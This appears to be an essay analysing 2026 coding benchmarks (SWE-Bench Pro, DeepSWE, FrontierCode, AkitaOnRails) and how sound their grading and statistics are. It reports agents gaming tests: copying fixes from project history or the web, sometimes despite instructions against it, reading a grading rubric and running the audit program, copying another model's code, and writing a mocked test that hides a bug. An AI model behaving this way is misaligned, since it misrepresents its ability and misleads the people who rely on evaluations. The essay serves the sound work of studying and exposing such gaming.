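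Some agents had passed SWE-Bench Pro by copying the accepted fix from the project history left in the test environments. Datacurve's judge found this in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed for each of Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Copied fixes made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The rate for Gemini models was around 1%, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did it. In his talk, Shi gave the 25% and 18% as shares of all runs, which doesn't fit the 12%.

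With at most 90 runs per model, 12% is only about ten runs. The leak is beyond doubt, because others found it independently. Poolside, a company that trains coding models, noticed the leak when one of its models improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, enough to put it in first place. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the jump to the project history. After they removed the history, the model looked for the fixes on GitHub, and then elsewhere on the web.

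*When the Ruler Is Wrong* describes Poolside's work as a replication of Datacurve's finding. Poolside's work confirms the leak, but Adams and colleagues give no copying rates for Claude. They also show that OpenAI's models sometimes look up answers. On a Terminal-Bench task to extract the moves from a video of the text game Zork, GPT-5.4 searched a site used by speedrunners, people who compete to finish games quickly.

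A larger study came from Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Most of the copying went through the public web, which the auditor saw in 57% of runs, compared with 9% for the project history. Jain then closed both routes and ran the models again:

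| Model | Open access | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor's own model lost the most, which makes the study more credible.

Copying inflates a score by much less than the copying rate suggests. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without help. The same may be true of Opus 4.6. Datacurve found copying in 25% of its passes, but Jain's result suggests that it would have solved nearly all of those tasks anyway. It may also have copied less in Cursor's setup, since Jain found that the wording of the instructions affects how often models copy.

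Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the agent was told. A programmer who asks for a bug fix would usually be glad to hear that one already exists. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to Pro's instructions forbidding copying, and the model they tested copied less but didn't stop. Copying after that instruction is harder to excuse. VentureBeat suggested that the behaviour could count as resourcefulness, and quoted no reply from Anthropic. The label doesn't matter for the benchmark, because a copied fix doesn't show whether the model could have written it.

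### Does a wider spread mean a better test?

Datacurve's main claim for DeepSWE was that it separates models that look alike elsewhere. On SWE-Bench Pro the models it compared lay within 30 points of each other, and on DeepSWE they spread over 70. In June, Datacurve revised the setup and ran some of the models again. These are the scores at each model's best effort setting:

| Model | First version | Version 1.1 |
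|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | – |

Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% on SWE-Bench Pro to zero on DeepSWE.

The change is clearest for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety had disagreed about which was better on SWE-Bench Pro, but GPT-5.4 solved twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6 on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5's 16-point lead over Opus 4.7 is too large to be luck, since the standard error of that gap is about 4.5 points under the same assumptions as for Real-SWE. The 2-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is smaller than the standard error and could easily be chance.

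DeepSWE separated the models only about as well as Pro had, though with far fewer tasks. Its range of scores was 2.3 times as wide, but each score was less precise. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.7 points on DeepSWE's 113 tasks and 1.8 points on Pro's 731 public tasks, so a gap has to be about 2.5 times as wide on DeepSWE to be equally convincing. The four runs per task help DeepSWE a little.

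DeepSWE's real advantage has to come from fairer grading and answers that aren't online, because adding tasks doesn't fix unfair grading or keep answers offline. A wider spread of scores can't show that DeepSWE has this advantage. *When the Ruler Is Wrong* points out that any harder test will separate models that had bunched near the top of an easier one. A test can also spread models out for a bad reason, as SWE-rebench's first harness did when it left Qwen2.5-Coder stuck on formatting errors.

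Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* offers a better check, using 36,289 results from 68 test subjects (models or configurations). It fits a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing, in which the probability of solving a task is

p = σ(θ − z + c)

where θ is the subject's ability, z is the task's difficulty, c is an adjustment for the test conditions, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The lab fitted the model on 80% of the results and predicted the rest. Given one success and one failure from the held-out results, the fitted model assigns the higher probability to the success 84.5% of the time. DeepSWE's results are thus fairly consistent, and a large part of the pattern comes down to some models being better than others at this kind of task. But a consistent test can still measure something that developers don't need.

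The spread in the leading models' scores didn't last either. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), a September launch announcement by the maker of the coding agent Devin, compares its new model with five of the strongest rivals. All six score between 67% and 74% on DeepSWE 1.1, too close together to rank. On Terminal-Bench 4 they range from 20% to 58%. The open-weight Kimi K3 is one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE but 34 points behind it on Terminal-Bench. A developer who chose tests by their spread would have had to abandon DeepSWE within four months. Artificial Analysis dropped it from its coding index in October, according to the firm's *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

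Some models whose scores were too close to separate still differed in cost. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5 cost $21.63 per task at its best setting and GPT-5.5 cost $7.23, while their scores differed by 3 points.

### Outside checks and revisions

Datacurve published the tasks, tests, reference solutions and agents' runs, and outsiders soon found mistakes. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran every reference solution through its own verifier, which took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. All 113 failed at first, but only four failed when he tried again after finding that his machine was missing a component. He left open whether those four tasks were broken from the start or had stopped working when other software changed. Either way, a correct solution might have failed on them.

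A commenter on the forum Hacker News looked at the *DeepSWE* task with the worst results. Every model had failed it on all four attempts, and the runs he opened had failed because the test environment couldn't connect to a browser. Faults like these lower all scores by a few points and hardly affect the ranking. They also don't explain why the leading models still scored around 70% in September.

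Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes the June revision. Datacurve repaired dependencies, removed unreliable tests and began grading each solution in a fresh environment so that an agent can't tamper with the grading. It also deleted all project history from after each task's starting point. VentureBeat had reported that the first version already contained only the starting point, but Datacurve acknowledged that an agent might have found later changes in that version. Datacurve searched the projects for anything resembling its own solutions and found nothing as of 5 June, so the earlier scores don't seem to have benefited from copying.

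Most scores moved by less than 4 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 9, more than the variation between runs would explain, so the setup had probably been lowering its score. This matters when comparing models in the middle of the DeepSWE table.

The common harness, mini-SWE-agent, may also be unfair because it lacks editing tools that OpenAI and Anthropic train their models with. Datacurve responded with a trial in which mini-SWE-agent matched or beat the companies' own harnesses. But the trial covered ten tasks with one run each, and Kim is right that this is too little to show anything. Vals AI's results on SWE-bench Verified are more useful. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to the companies' own tools lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 3 points more than it lowered Opus 4.8's. If the same held on DeepSWE, GPT-5.5's 12-point lead over Opus 4.8 would shrink to about 9.

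### Public tasks and a seller of training data

Datacurve called DeepSWE "contamination free" at launch. A Hacker News commenter who runs a competing benchmark objected that this would be true only at first. Anyone can download the tasks and their solutions with a command given in Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the benchmark's documentation. By Shi's talk in the summer, the label had become "contamination-resistant". In October, the highest score on LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a score-tracking page, was 79%, which Meta had reported for its own model. Without private tasks for comparison, outsiders can't tell how much of the score of a model released that late comes from having seen the answers. Keeping the tasks private would have avoided this problem, but Kim couldn't have done his audit without access to them.

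Shi said that Datacurve uses DeepSWE to check whether its training data improves models, and that the company helps AI labs track their own models on the test. As with Nebius's training tasks, a lab could use such data to raise its score without seeing the answers. Another Hacker News commenter asked why anyone would release a test on which the best model already scored 70%, and got the reply that Datacurve could sell labs the data to gain the remaining 30 points.

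Datacurve had the same interest in the audit, because Scale AI is also a data company and Datacurve was judging a competitor's product against its own. Scale AI's later repairs to SWE-Bench Pro support the audit's criticism of it. There is no comparable evidence for the claim that DeepSWE is nearly free of errors, and Kim's four failures are evidence against it.

DeepSWE's verifiers check whether code works but not whether it is well written or easy to maintain, as a commenter in ammar_x's thread pointed out. A project's maintainer could therefore reject a solution that passes every hidden test.

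## FrontierCode: would a project accept the code?

On 8 June 2026, about two weeks after DeepSWE came out, Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainer would merge a model's change, meaning accept it into the project. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can already write code that works, so the question now is whether they can write good code. They cite experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high scores on older coding tests often produced changes that maintainers wouldn't have accepted.

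Cognition's agent, Devin, gives customers access to some of the models that FrontierCode ranks, and the company also trains coding models of its own.

### Tasks written by maintainers

More than 20 maintainers wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks for 36 of their own repositories. The projects include Celery, which runs background jobs for Python programs, and the workplace chat program Mattermost. Each task took more than 40 hours, so the full set took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years for one person working full time.

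The model receives a request about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, along with the project's rules for testing, formatting and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would. The verifier then combines several kinds of check:

- Hidden tests check that the change works, and the project's own build and style checks have to pass.
- The model's own tests have to fail on the original code. This shows that they detect something, although a test of a new function will fail on the old code simply because the function doesn't exist yet.
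- Limits on files and lines catch changes that spread further than they need to.
- An LLM judge assesses whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

For open-ended tasks, a tool called mutagent uses a language model to adapt the hidden tests, or the program's code, to the names and wording the agent chose. This would have prevented the "get_annotation" failure in SWE-bench Verified, but a careless adaptation could hide a real bug.

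Each author tried to cheat their own task by submitting lazy or incorrect solutions. They also wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference, to check that it passed, and four more meant to earn different scores. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task.

Lu and colleagues published one task in detail. It comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The model has to write a function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error, the usual channel for warnings. The maintainer wants every warning to go through this function, including every line of the warnings that run to several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and wrote the others directly to standard error.

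Both versions print the same text today. But if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING writes, Opus's warnings would be split between two places. The maintainer made this a blocking check, so Opus's solution gets zero.

A reviewer would be right to ask for the change, but in a real project the maintainer could merge the code after one comment and a small correction. FrontierCode has no second round, so it measures how often a maintainer would accept the first version, and a nearly finished submission scores zero, the same as a useless one.

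### How the scoring works

A solution passes if it clears every blocking check. Its score also depends on the remaining checks, which cover qualities such as style and readability. According to Artificial Analysis, a solution in the current version scores zero if it fails any blocking check and 70% to 100% if it passes them all.

Suppose a model has to fix an export function that ignores the user's time zone. The blocking checks are that the export works, that nothing else breaks, and that the model edits only the export code. Passing all three earns 70%. The solution can earn another 15 points for reusing the project's existing time-zone function, 10 for clear names and 5 for updating the documentation. A working solution that reuses the function but has unclear names and no documentation gets 85%. An otherwise perfect solution that also tidies up an unrelated file gets zero. If a model's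 five attempts earn 85%, 85%, 100%, 0% and 0%, its pass rate is 60% and its score is 54%.

The two measures can rank models differently. A model that passes 50% of its tasks and averages 80% on those has a score of 40%. A model that passes only 45% but averages 95% on those has a score of about 43%. The second model scores higher because it would write cleaner changes, even though fewer of them would be accepted.

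Large differences in score can't be reversed this way. Each passing solution scores between 70% and 100%, so a model's pass rate is at least as high as its score and at most 1.43 times as high. In practice the two seem close. At the end of June, Cognition (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% on the full set of tasks, so its passing solutions earned 93% on average.

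### The launch results

FrontierCode started with three nested sets. Diamond had the 50 hardest tasks, Main had those and the next 50, and Extended had all 150. Cognition ran every model five times at each of its effort settings and reported the setting with the best average.

Claude Opus 4.8 led on Diamond with 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. With only 50 tasks, the standard error of Opus's 7-point lead is about 4 points under the same assumptions as for Real-SWE, so the lead could still be luck. Reporting each model's best setting also slightly favors models with more settings, and would add one or two points on Diamond for a model with five equally good ones. The difference in token use is much clearer, as Opus used up to four times as many tokens as GPT-5.5.

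Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, took the 13.4% to mean that maintainers would reject the other 86.6% of Opus's changes. That confuses score with pass rate. If the 70% minimum already applied at launch, up to 19% of the changes passed. Its more serious mistake is treating the hardest third of the tasks as typical. Opus scored 51.8% on Extended, so it must have passed more than half of the Extended tasks.

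Because the sets are nested, their scores also show how a model did on the easier tasks. This calculation assumes that the same effort setting was best on all three sets. Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model at launch:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% | 10 points |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% | 27 points |
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% | 8 points |

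The middle 50 tasks separated these two models far better than Diamond, which produced the headline result. On the easiest 50, a developer would have noticed little difference between them.

### The claim of 81% fewer errors

Lu and colleagues make two versions of this claim. They say FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, where a false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. They also say it produces 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks". Misclassifications would also include false negatives, which are good solutions that the verifier rejects. These are different claims, and it would be a coincidence if both figures were exactly 81%.

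The figure comes from Cognition's own analysis of agents' runs. Lu and colleagues don't give the number of runs or explain who decided which solutions were wrong. For a rough comparison, Datacurve's audit found false positives in 8.5% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro. A rate 81% lower would be about 1.6%, still higher than the 0.3% Datacurve measured for its own DeepSWE.

A strict verifier can also easily achieve a low false positive rate, since one that rejected everything would have no false positives. FrontierCode's many blocking checks make false negatives the bigger danger, but the first version of the claim leaves them out.

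### From version 1.0 to 2.0

When Cognition announced Sonnet 5's score, it warned that upcoming changes to the benchmark might slightly change the rankings. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the revised version, which has only the Main and Extended sets. A run scores zero if the agent consulted a source that contained the solution, but other internet use is allowed. Agents had been passing SWE-Bench Pro by finding the accepted fix online, and FrontierCode's tasks also come from public projects.

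The top scores on version 1.1 soon bunched together. Cognition released version 2.0 on 27 October, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on both versions, each at its best effort setting:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
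| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

Version 2.0 has 132 tasks, from 55% more repositories than before. The tasks include fixing security problems and making programs faster. Their reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

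The scores on FrontierCode 1.1 span 11 points, only about twice the standard error of a single score. On 2.0 they span 28 points, and each score is slightly more precise because there are more tasks. Version 2.0 therefore separates these models better than 1.1 does, whereas DeepSWE's wider spread came with less precise scores. The seven models other than SWE-2 are in the same order on both versions, except that the bottom two swapped places. So most of the differences on 2.0 were already visible on 1.1, but were too small to rely on.

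The two leaders still can't be ranked, since they are less than 3 points apart. But both must have passed more tasks than any of the other six. Given their scores, Grok 4.7 passed at most 41% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed at least 42.8%.

Some of the drop in scores comes from stricter grading. Tasks now have 43% more blocking checks, and failing any one of them results in a zero, so a model's score can fall even if its code is just as good. For example, a model with a 95% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, passes 60% of tasks with ten checks but only 49% with fourteen.

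Many of the new checks concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a solution that fixes only the first fails. This resembles a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests covered problems that the issue didn't mention. A hidden requirement is fair if a careful programmer could discover it from the request and the code. Expecting a solution to fix other copies of a bug is fair because a good programmer would look for them, but nobody could have discovered that a function had to be called "get_annotation". It is less clear whether the jsonschema check is fair. The request asks for LOG_WARNING in every warning, and Opus did use it in each one, but only for the first line.

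### Cognition's own models

In September, Cognition advertised SWE-2 with its score on FrontierCode 1.1, writing that the model was within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 and 64% cheaper. A one-point difference means little on 100 tasks, but the price was a good reason to consider SWE-2. Cognition had built the benchmark, chosen its grading rules and trained the model. It also offers SWE-2 in Devin alongside other companies' models, so it benefits if customers think SWE-2 is nearly as good as those models.

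Users had raised this objection in July, when Cognition launched SWE-2's predecessor, SWE-1.7. In the Hacker News thread that mekpro started, *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence*, a commenter noted that the toolmaker Cursor's model also did well on Cursor's benchmark. The commenter argued that both companies probably draw their training data and tests from records of how customers use their tools, so their models would suit their tests without any deliberate deception.

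That explanation doesn't fit FrontierCode well, because maintainers wrote its tasks. But a model could still learn Cognition's idea of good code if the company grades its training exercises in a similar way. In that case, Cognition's models should do better on FrontierCode than on tests that other people built. Cognition's September results allow a comparison, with Kimi K3 as the reference point. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further:

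| Test | SWE-2 against Kimi K3 | SWE-1.7 against Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | +5.8 points | −2.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +4.5 points | −6.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | +5.8 points | −13.9 points |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | +4.5 points | −30.8 points |

SWE-2 shows no sign of a particular advantage on FrontierCode. Cognition's training improved its scores about as much on the other three tests as on FrontierCode. SWE-2 also kept its lead over Kimi K3 on version 2.0, scoring 6.2 points higher even though the tasks had changed.

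SWE-1.7's scores look suspicious. It almost matched Kimi K3 on Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode, but trailed it by 31 points on DeepSWE, a discrepancy too large to be luck. SWE-1.7 may have learned the habits that FrontierCode rewards. It may also have been bad at the large additions that DeepSWE requires, and most models scored close together on FrontierCode 1.1 anyway. The commenters were right to want results from other tests, and the ones Cognition later published support them more than FrontierCode did.

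Cognition's record since then is better. It has published comparisons in which its own model doesn't come first. Seven weeks after advertising SWE-2's score of 50.0%, it released a new version of the benchmark on which SWE-2 scored 23.9% and fell from third place to sixth. A company that cared only about promoting SWE-2 would have kept the old version longer.

The outside maintainers also make it harder for Cognition to include tasks that favour a particular model, because more than 20 of them wrote the tasks and they have their own reputations to protect. But Cognition's researchers have the final say on every task, and they choose the harness. Epoch AI lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among the harnesses used, so some differences between models may come from the harnesses instead.

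Artificial Analysis has since run the version 2.0 tasks itself, with its own choice of LLM judge. A rerun like this can expose a wrongly reported score, but it can't show whether the tasks or checks are biased, because Artificial Analysis uses Cognition's tasks and checks.

### Private tasks

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's requests, hidden tests and grading rules private so that labs can't download them and train on them. OpenAI had found such contamination in every leading model it tested on SWE-bench Verified.

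The protection is incomplete because the projects are public. Many tasks come from changes that a project has already accepted, and a model may have seen those changes in training. Cognition often improves on the original change. In version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the project's own change in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0. For the remaining tasks, about 26, the full reference solution may be online. Even an improved solution may share most of its code with the public one.

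Agents can also look for the original change during the test. A scanner gives a run zero if the agent opened the source pull request or downloaded the project's later code. Claude Opus 5.5 judges less clear cases, such as downloading from a copy of the repository, and decides whether a passing run should count. Because Opus 5.5 is also the top-ranked model, Cognition could reduce suspicion of favouritism by adding a second judge from another company, as Ehrenberg did for Senior SWE-Bench.

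Because the tasks are private, most outsiders also can't audit them the way Kim audited DeepSWE and OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. Mistakes matter more on FrontierCode because a single bad blocking check gives good solutions a score of zero. If Cognition chose the hardest tasks for Diamond by how badly models did on them, tasks with bad checks would be overrepresented there. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

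Cognition has full access to the tasks and also trains models that compete on them, so customers have to trust that it hasn't trained on the tasks. There is no evidence that it has, and SWE-2's results on other tests suggest that it didn't gain much if it did.

Like Pigott and Snorkel AI, Cognition could publish some tasks without giving up the current test. It has replaced version 1.1 on its public leaderboard, so it could release any 1.1 tasks it didn't reuse in 2.0, along with their blocking checks. Other maintainers could then judge whether they would have rejected the same code.

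## Tests run by single developers in 2026

More than 20 maintainers wrote FrontierCode's tasks, but some developers still build coding tests alone, as Gauthier did with Aider. *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* (ezyang, 2025) encourages all programmers who work with language models to build their own. Programmers already have suitable problems from their everyday work, so a small private test takes little extra effort.

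Fabio Akita, who writes the blog AkitaOnRails, has graded dozens of models on one large assignment for his LLM Coding Benchmark. None of the models in his ranking is his own. Stanislav Khromov's SvelteBench scores short exercises automatically. Senko Rašić publishes games that models have written, without scoring them.

### One application from start to finish

For AkitaOnRails' *LLM Coding Benchmark (May 2026)*, Akita asks each model to build a chat website like ChatGPT using Ruby on Rails, a framework for web applications, and RubyLLM, a library that connects Ruby programs to language models. In version 1 of the test, he read the code and graded it from 0 to 100 on eight qualities. The three largest weights were 25%, 20% and 15%.

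This version became too easy for the best models. By July 2026, 15 of its 40 results were in the top tier, and the leaders all scored between 92 and 97. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026) reported a technical tie with Claude Opus, while Mercor reported a 20-point lead for Fable 5 on its own test. Top scores on Akita's test were already so high that it couldn't have shown a 20-point lead.

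On 30 July AkitaOnRails (2026) introduced version 2, which has 14 goals, ten graded qualities and three phases. In the first phase, the model builds the website. The site has to show replies piece by piece as the chat model produces them, keep conversations after a restart, and work with two server processes running at once. It also has to give the chat model two tools, a clock and a calculator, and keep failed replies out of the history later sent to the chat model.

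The second phase checks the application by running it, and claims in the documentation that a feature works do not count. The checks include starting the server, making the chat model use its tools, holding a conversation across both server processes, and restarting to see whether the history is still there.

In the third phase, the model reviews its own work, marking each goal as a pass, a partial pass or a failure and citing evidence such as a test or a line of code. Honesty is worth up to 15 points, and a model earns more by admitting a fault than by claiming a success that the audit disproves. SWE-bench and FrontierCode don't reward such admissions, although a programmer who has delegated a whole project needs to know which parts don't work. Akita gives no other weights for version 2 in his post. He keeps the details of the rubric, the prompts and all the generated code in a public repository.

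Of the first 31 models tested on version 2, 15 scored 90 or more. Claude Fable 5 led with 96, followed by Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 with 95 each.

### Three releases in August

About two weeks later, AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* added five more models. Qwen 3.8 Max made the largest gain in the benchmark's history, scoring 92, up from 51 for its predecessor, Qwen 3.7 Max.

Qwen 3.7 Max, the older model, misused RubyLLM's "ask" function. A chat program has to send the earlier conversation along with each new message and label who wrote what. Qwen 3.7 Max passed the whole history to "ask", which packs its input into a single message from the user. The chat model would therefore have received its own earlier replies labeled as the user's words. Qwen 3.7 Max also wrote a test for this feature, but the test replaced the library with an imitation that accepted the wrong call,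 so it couldn't catch the mistake. Qwen 3.8 Max used the right functions, and they matched the installed library's source code.

The improvement is real, but smaller than the 41-point gain suggests. Several of the 14 goals depend on RubyLLM, so one mistake about the library can damage much of the application. On a benchmark with a hundred separate tasks, the same mistake might have affected only one or two. Akita also ran each Qwen model only once, and Qwen 3.7 Max might have used the right function on another attempt.

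The new model's result also shows that some serious faults lower the score only slightly. Qwen 3.8 Max reported that its website ran on two server processes, but it had left out a line of configuration, so the site ran on one. It got 8 points for concurrency, and GLM 5.3, whose two processes worked, got 9.

GLM 5.3 scored 94, two points behind Claude Fable 5. Its predecessors GLM 5 and GLM 5.2 scored 83 and 92. Akita attributes the latest gain to the working server processes, more thorough measurement of test coverage, and a way to estimate token use when the provider doesn't report it. He calls GLM 5.3 a candidate for the lead but says one or two points are noise. By that standard, the test places GLM 5.3 among the leading models but can't rank it within that group.

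Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.5 both scored 92 in the OpenCode harness. Akita called this the first time a new generation had brought no improvement. But he also ran both models in xAI's own harness, grok CLI, where Grok 4.6 scored 93 and Grok 4.5 scored 91. The models therefore tied in only one of the two harnesses, though the two-point gap in the other is too small to show a clear difference.

### The two voided runs

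The other two models in that round were Gemini 3.7 Flash and a version of Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on Akita's own graphics card. He threw out the first run of each.

The website has to specify which language model will answer its users. Akita takes off points if the name is out of date, and almost every model loses them because it writes "claude-sonnet-4.6" when the current model is Claude Sonnet 5. Only three models had got this right before Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in its first run.

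Gemini had found the name in Akita's files. While building the website, and again while reviewing it, the model had read the scoring rubric and the full report on version 2, including every competitor's score and audit. It had also run Akita's audit program on its own work eight times. It hadn't copied code from any other model's application.

Akita reran the test without giving Gemini access to the grading material. This time Gemini wrote "claude-sonnet-4.6", which confirmed that it couldn't produce the newer name on its own. It still scored 93, so it could complete the task without reading the rubric.

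Akita calls the first run cheating. The setup was partly at fault, because his post doesn't mention any instruction against opening those files, and an agent that explores the folders around its project will come across them. But the agent also ran the grading program eight times, which wasn't necessary for building a chat website.

In its first run, the small Qwen model copied code from an application built by the larger Qwen 3.8 Max. Akita read the log because the run had gone suspiciously well, and found that the model had opened the finished application 16 times and copied its interface and its method for streaming replies. He estimates that the run would have scored about 75. When he repeated it without other applications nearby, the model scored 51.

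The copied code was therefore worth about 24 points. On its own, the model used most of RubyLLM correctly, but replies appeared only after the user refreshed the page. It wrote no tests and didn't package the application for Docker, though the assignment required both. Its review disclosed all these faults, which earned it 14 of the 15 points for honesty, more than a quarter of its final score. For someone who only wants a working website, model scores are easier to compare without the honesty points.

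Akita isolated the test more strictly for Grok 4.6. He removed the rubric, the report, the audit program, his list of common deductions and all 44 applications by other models. Afterwards he searched the log and found that Grok hadn't opened any grading file or any other model's application.

Grok was the first model to run under these conditions. The older scores, including Claude Fable 5's 96, come from runs with weaker isolation, and Akita doesn't mention in his post that he searched their logs for the same behaviour. He could start with the three earlier models that named Claude Sonnet 5 correctly, since a correct name was the clue to this behaviour in Gemini's case, although these three may just have had newer training data.

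The deduction for using an older model's name is a poor measure of programming. The website works with the older name, and a model can't have learned the name of one released after its training data ended. The deduction mostly penalises models for their age. It hardly affects the ranking, since nearly all of them lose the points.

### How much is a point worth?

Akita traces the one-point difference between Grok 4.6's scores of 92 and 93 to the code the model wrote in each harness. In grok CLI, the model locked the file that stores conversations for the entire update, while in OpenCode it left a gap in which two simultaneous messages could overwrite each other. He attributes this difference to chance, not to the harness.

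Two close results from a strong model don't show that every score is accurate to within a point. Developers of benchmarks with many tasks can estimate the standard error from the variation between tasks, but Akita has one task and usually runs each model once. A second run of each model would help. The first round cost about $390 at API prices for the 29 models whose costs he recorded, so money is a smaller obstacle than the time he needs to read the code.

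The harness matters a great deal for some models. Akita runs Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex, and most models without a suitable harness of their own in OpenCode. He tried four models in both kinds:

| Model | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 92 | 93 |
| Grok 4.5 | 92 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62 | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18 | 55 |

Gemini scored low because a faulty connection to the model cut runs short. Grok 4.3 seems to have needed the extra structure of its own harness. Because models from different companies usually run in different harnesses, small differences between their scores are even harder to interpret. His table also mixes harnesses, listing Grok 4.5's score from the grok CLI and Grok 4.6's score from OpenCode.

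Costs depend on the harness too. Grok 4.6 used about 11 million tokens in each run, which cost $6.33 in OpenCode and $1.19 in grok CLI, where caching worked better. Kimi K3 tied Claude Opus 5 and cost $6.14 to Opus's $38.91, but some of that saving may come from differences in caching between harnesses. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, are easier to compare because both ran in Codex. Both scored 93, and Terra cost $16.92 while Sol cost about $45.

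The largest known error came from the grading. In July, AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) reported that a second audit had cut GPT-5.5's score on version 1 from 96 to 85 and GPT-5.4's from 97 to 95. The 11-point correction is larger than the gap between first place and the bottom of the top tier on version 2. Akita published the correction himself, and by then he had added a second judge who scored each project without knowing which model had written it.

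Other solo developers have found serious mistakes in their own work. msf's *Rebuilding the coding benchmark* (2026) describes a benchmark for models that run on a laptop. If a model's program crashed, the harness did not count the remaining tests, so an unstable program could look better than it was. The developer discarded the scoring method and built a new version.

On 1 July, AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026) reported in its headline that Claude Sonnet 5 had failed, with a score of 58. The model had invented functions that RubyLLM doesn't have. At the end of the month, it scored 95 on version 2 of the benchmark, running in Claude Code with more explicit requirements. Akita rightly warns that this isn't a 37-point improvement, because nearly everything about the test had changed. He concludes that the first result represented the model badly.

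### The same models on a second Rails test

A second Rails benchmark appeared in August on the framework's official website. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, gave models 21 small jobs in an existing application called Writebook, such as fixing a bug or a security problem, and ran each job three times. A later Ruby on Rails (2026) post added several of the models from Akita's August round. The Ruby on Rails (2026) post of 24 August covers Claude Sonnet 5, which solved 44 of its 63 runs. Seven models appear in both benchmarks:

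| Model | Akita's version 2 | Agents on Rails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95 | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 | 70% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94 | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | 84% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93 | 71% |
| Grok 4.6 | 92 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91 | 73% |

The two rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation close to 0 (identical rankings would have a correlation of 1).

Agents on Rails is also noisy, and suggests allowing for about 5 points of noise. For a score near 80%, that is right only if the three runs of a job agree no more often than they would by chance. If they agree as often as runs on Terminal-Bench do, the standard error is 7 to 8 points. But Claude Opus 5's 22-point lead over Claude Sonnet 5 is probably real, because it is about two and a half times its standard error under the assumptions used for Real-SWE. The two models were equal in Akita's test.

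Both results could be correct, since building a new website and repairing an old one are different kinds of work. Akita himself says that a lower-scoring model might do better on someone's 15-year-old program. Still, Agents on Rails does not support his ranking of the top models.

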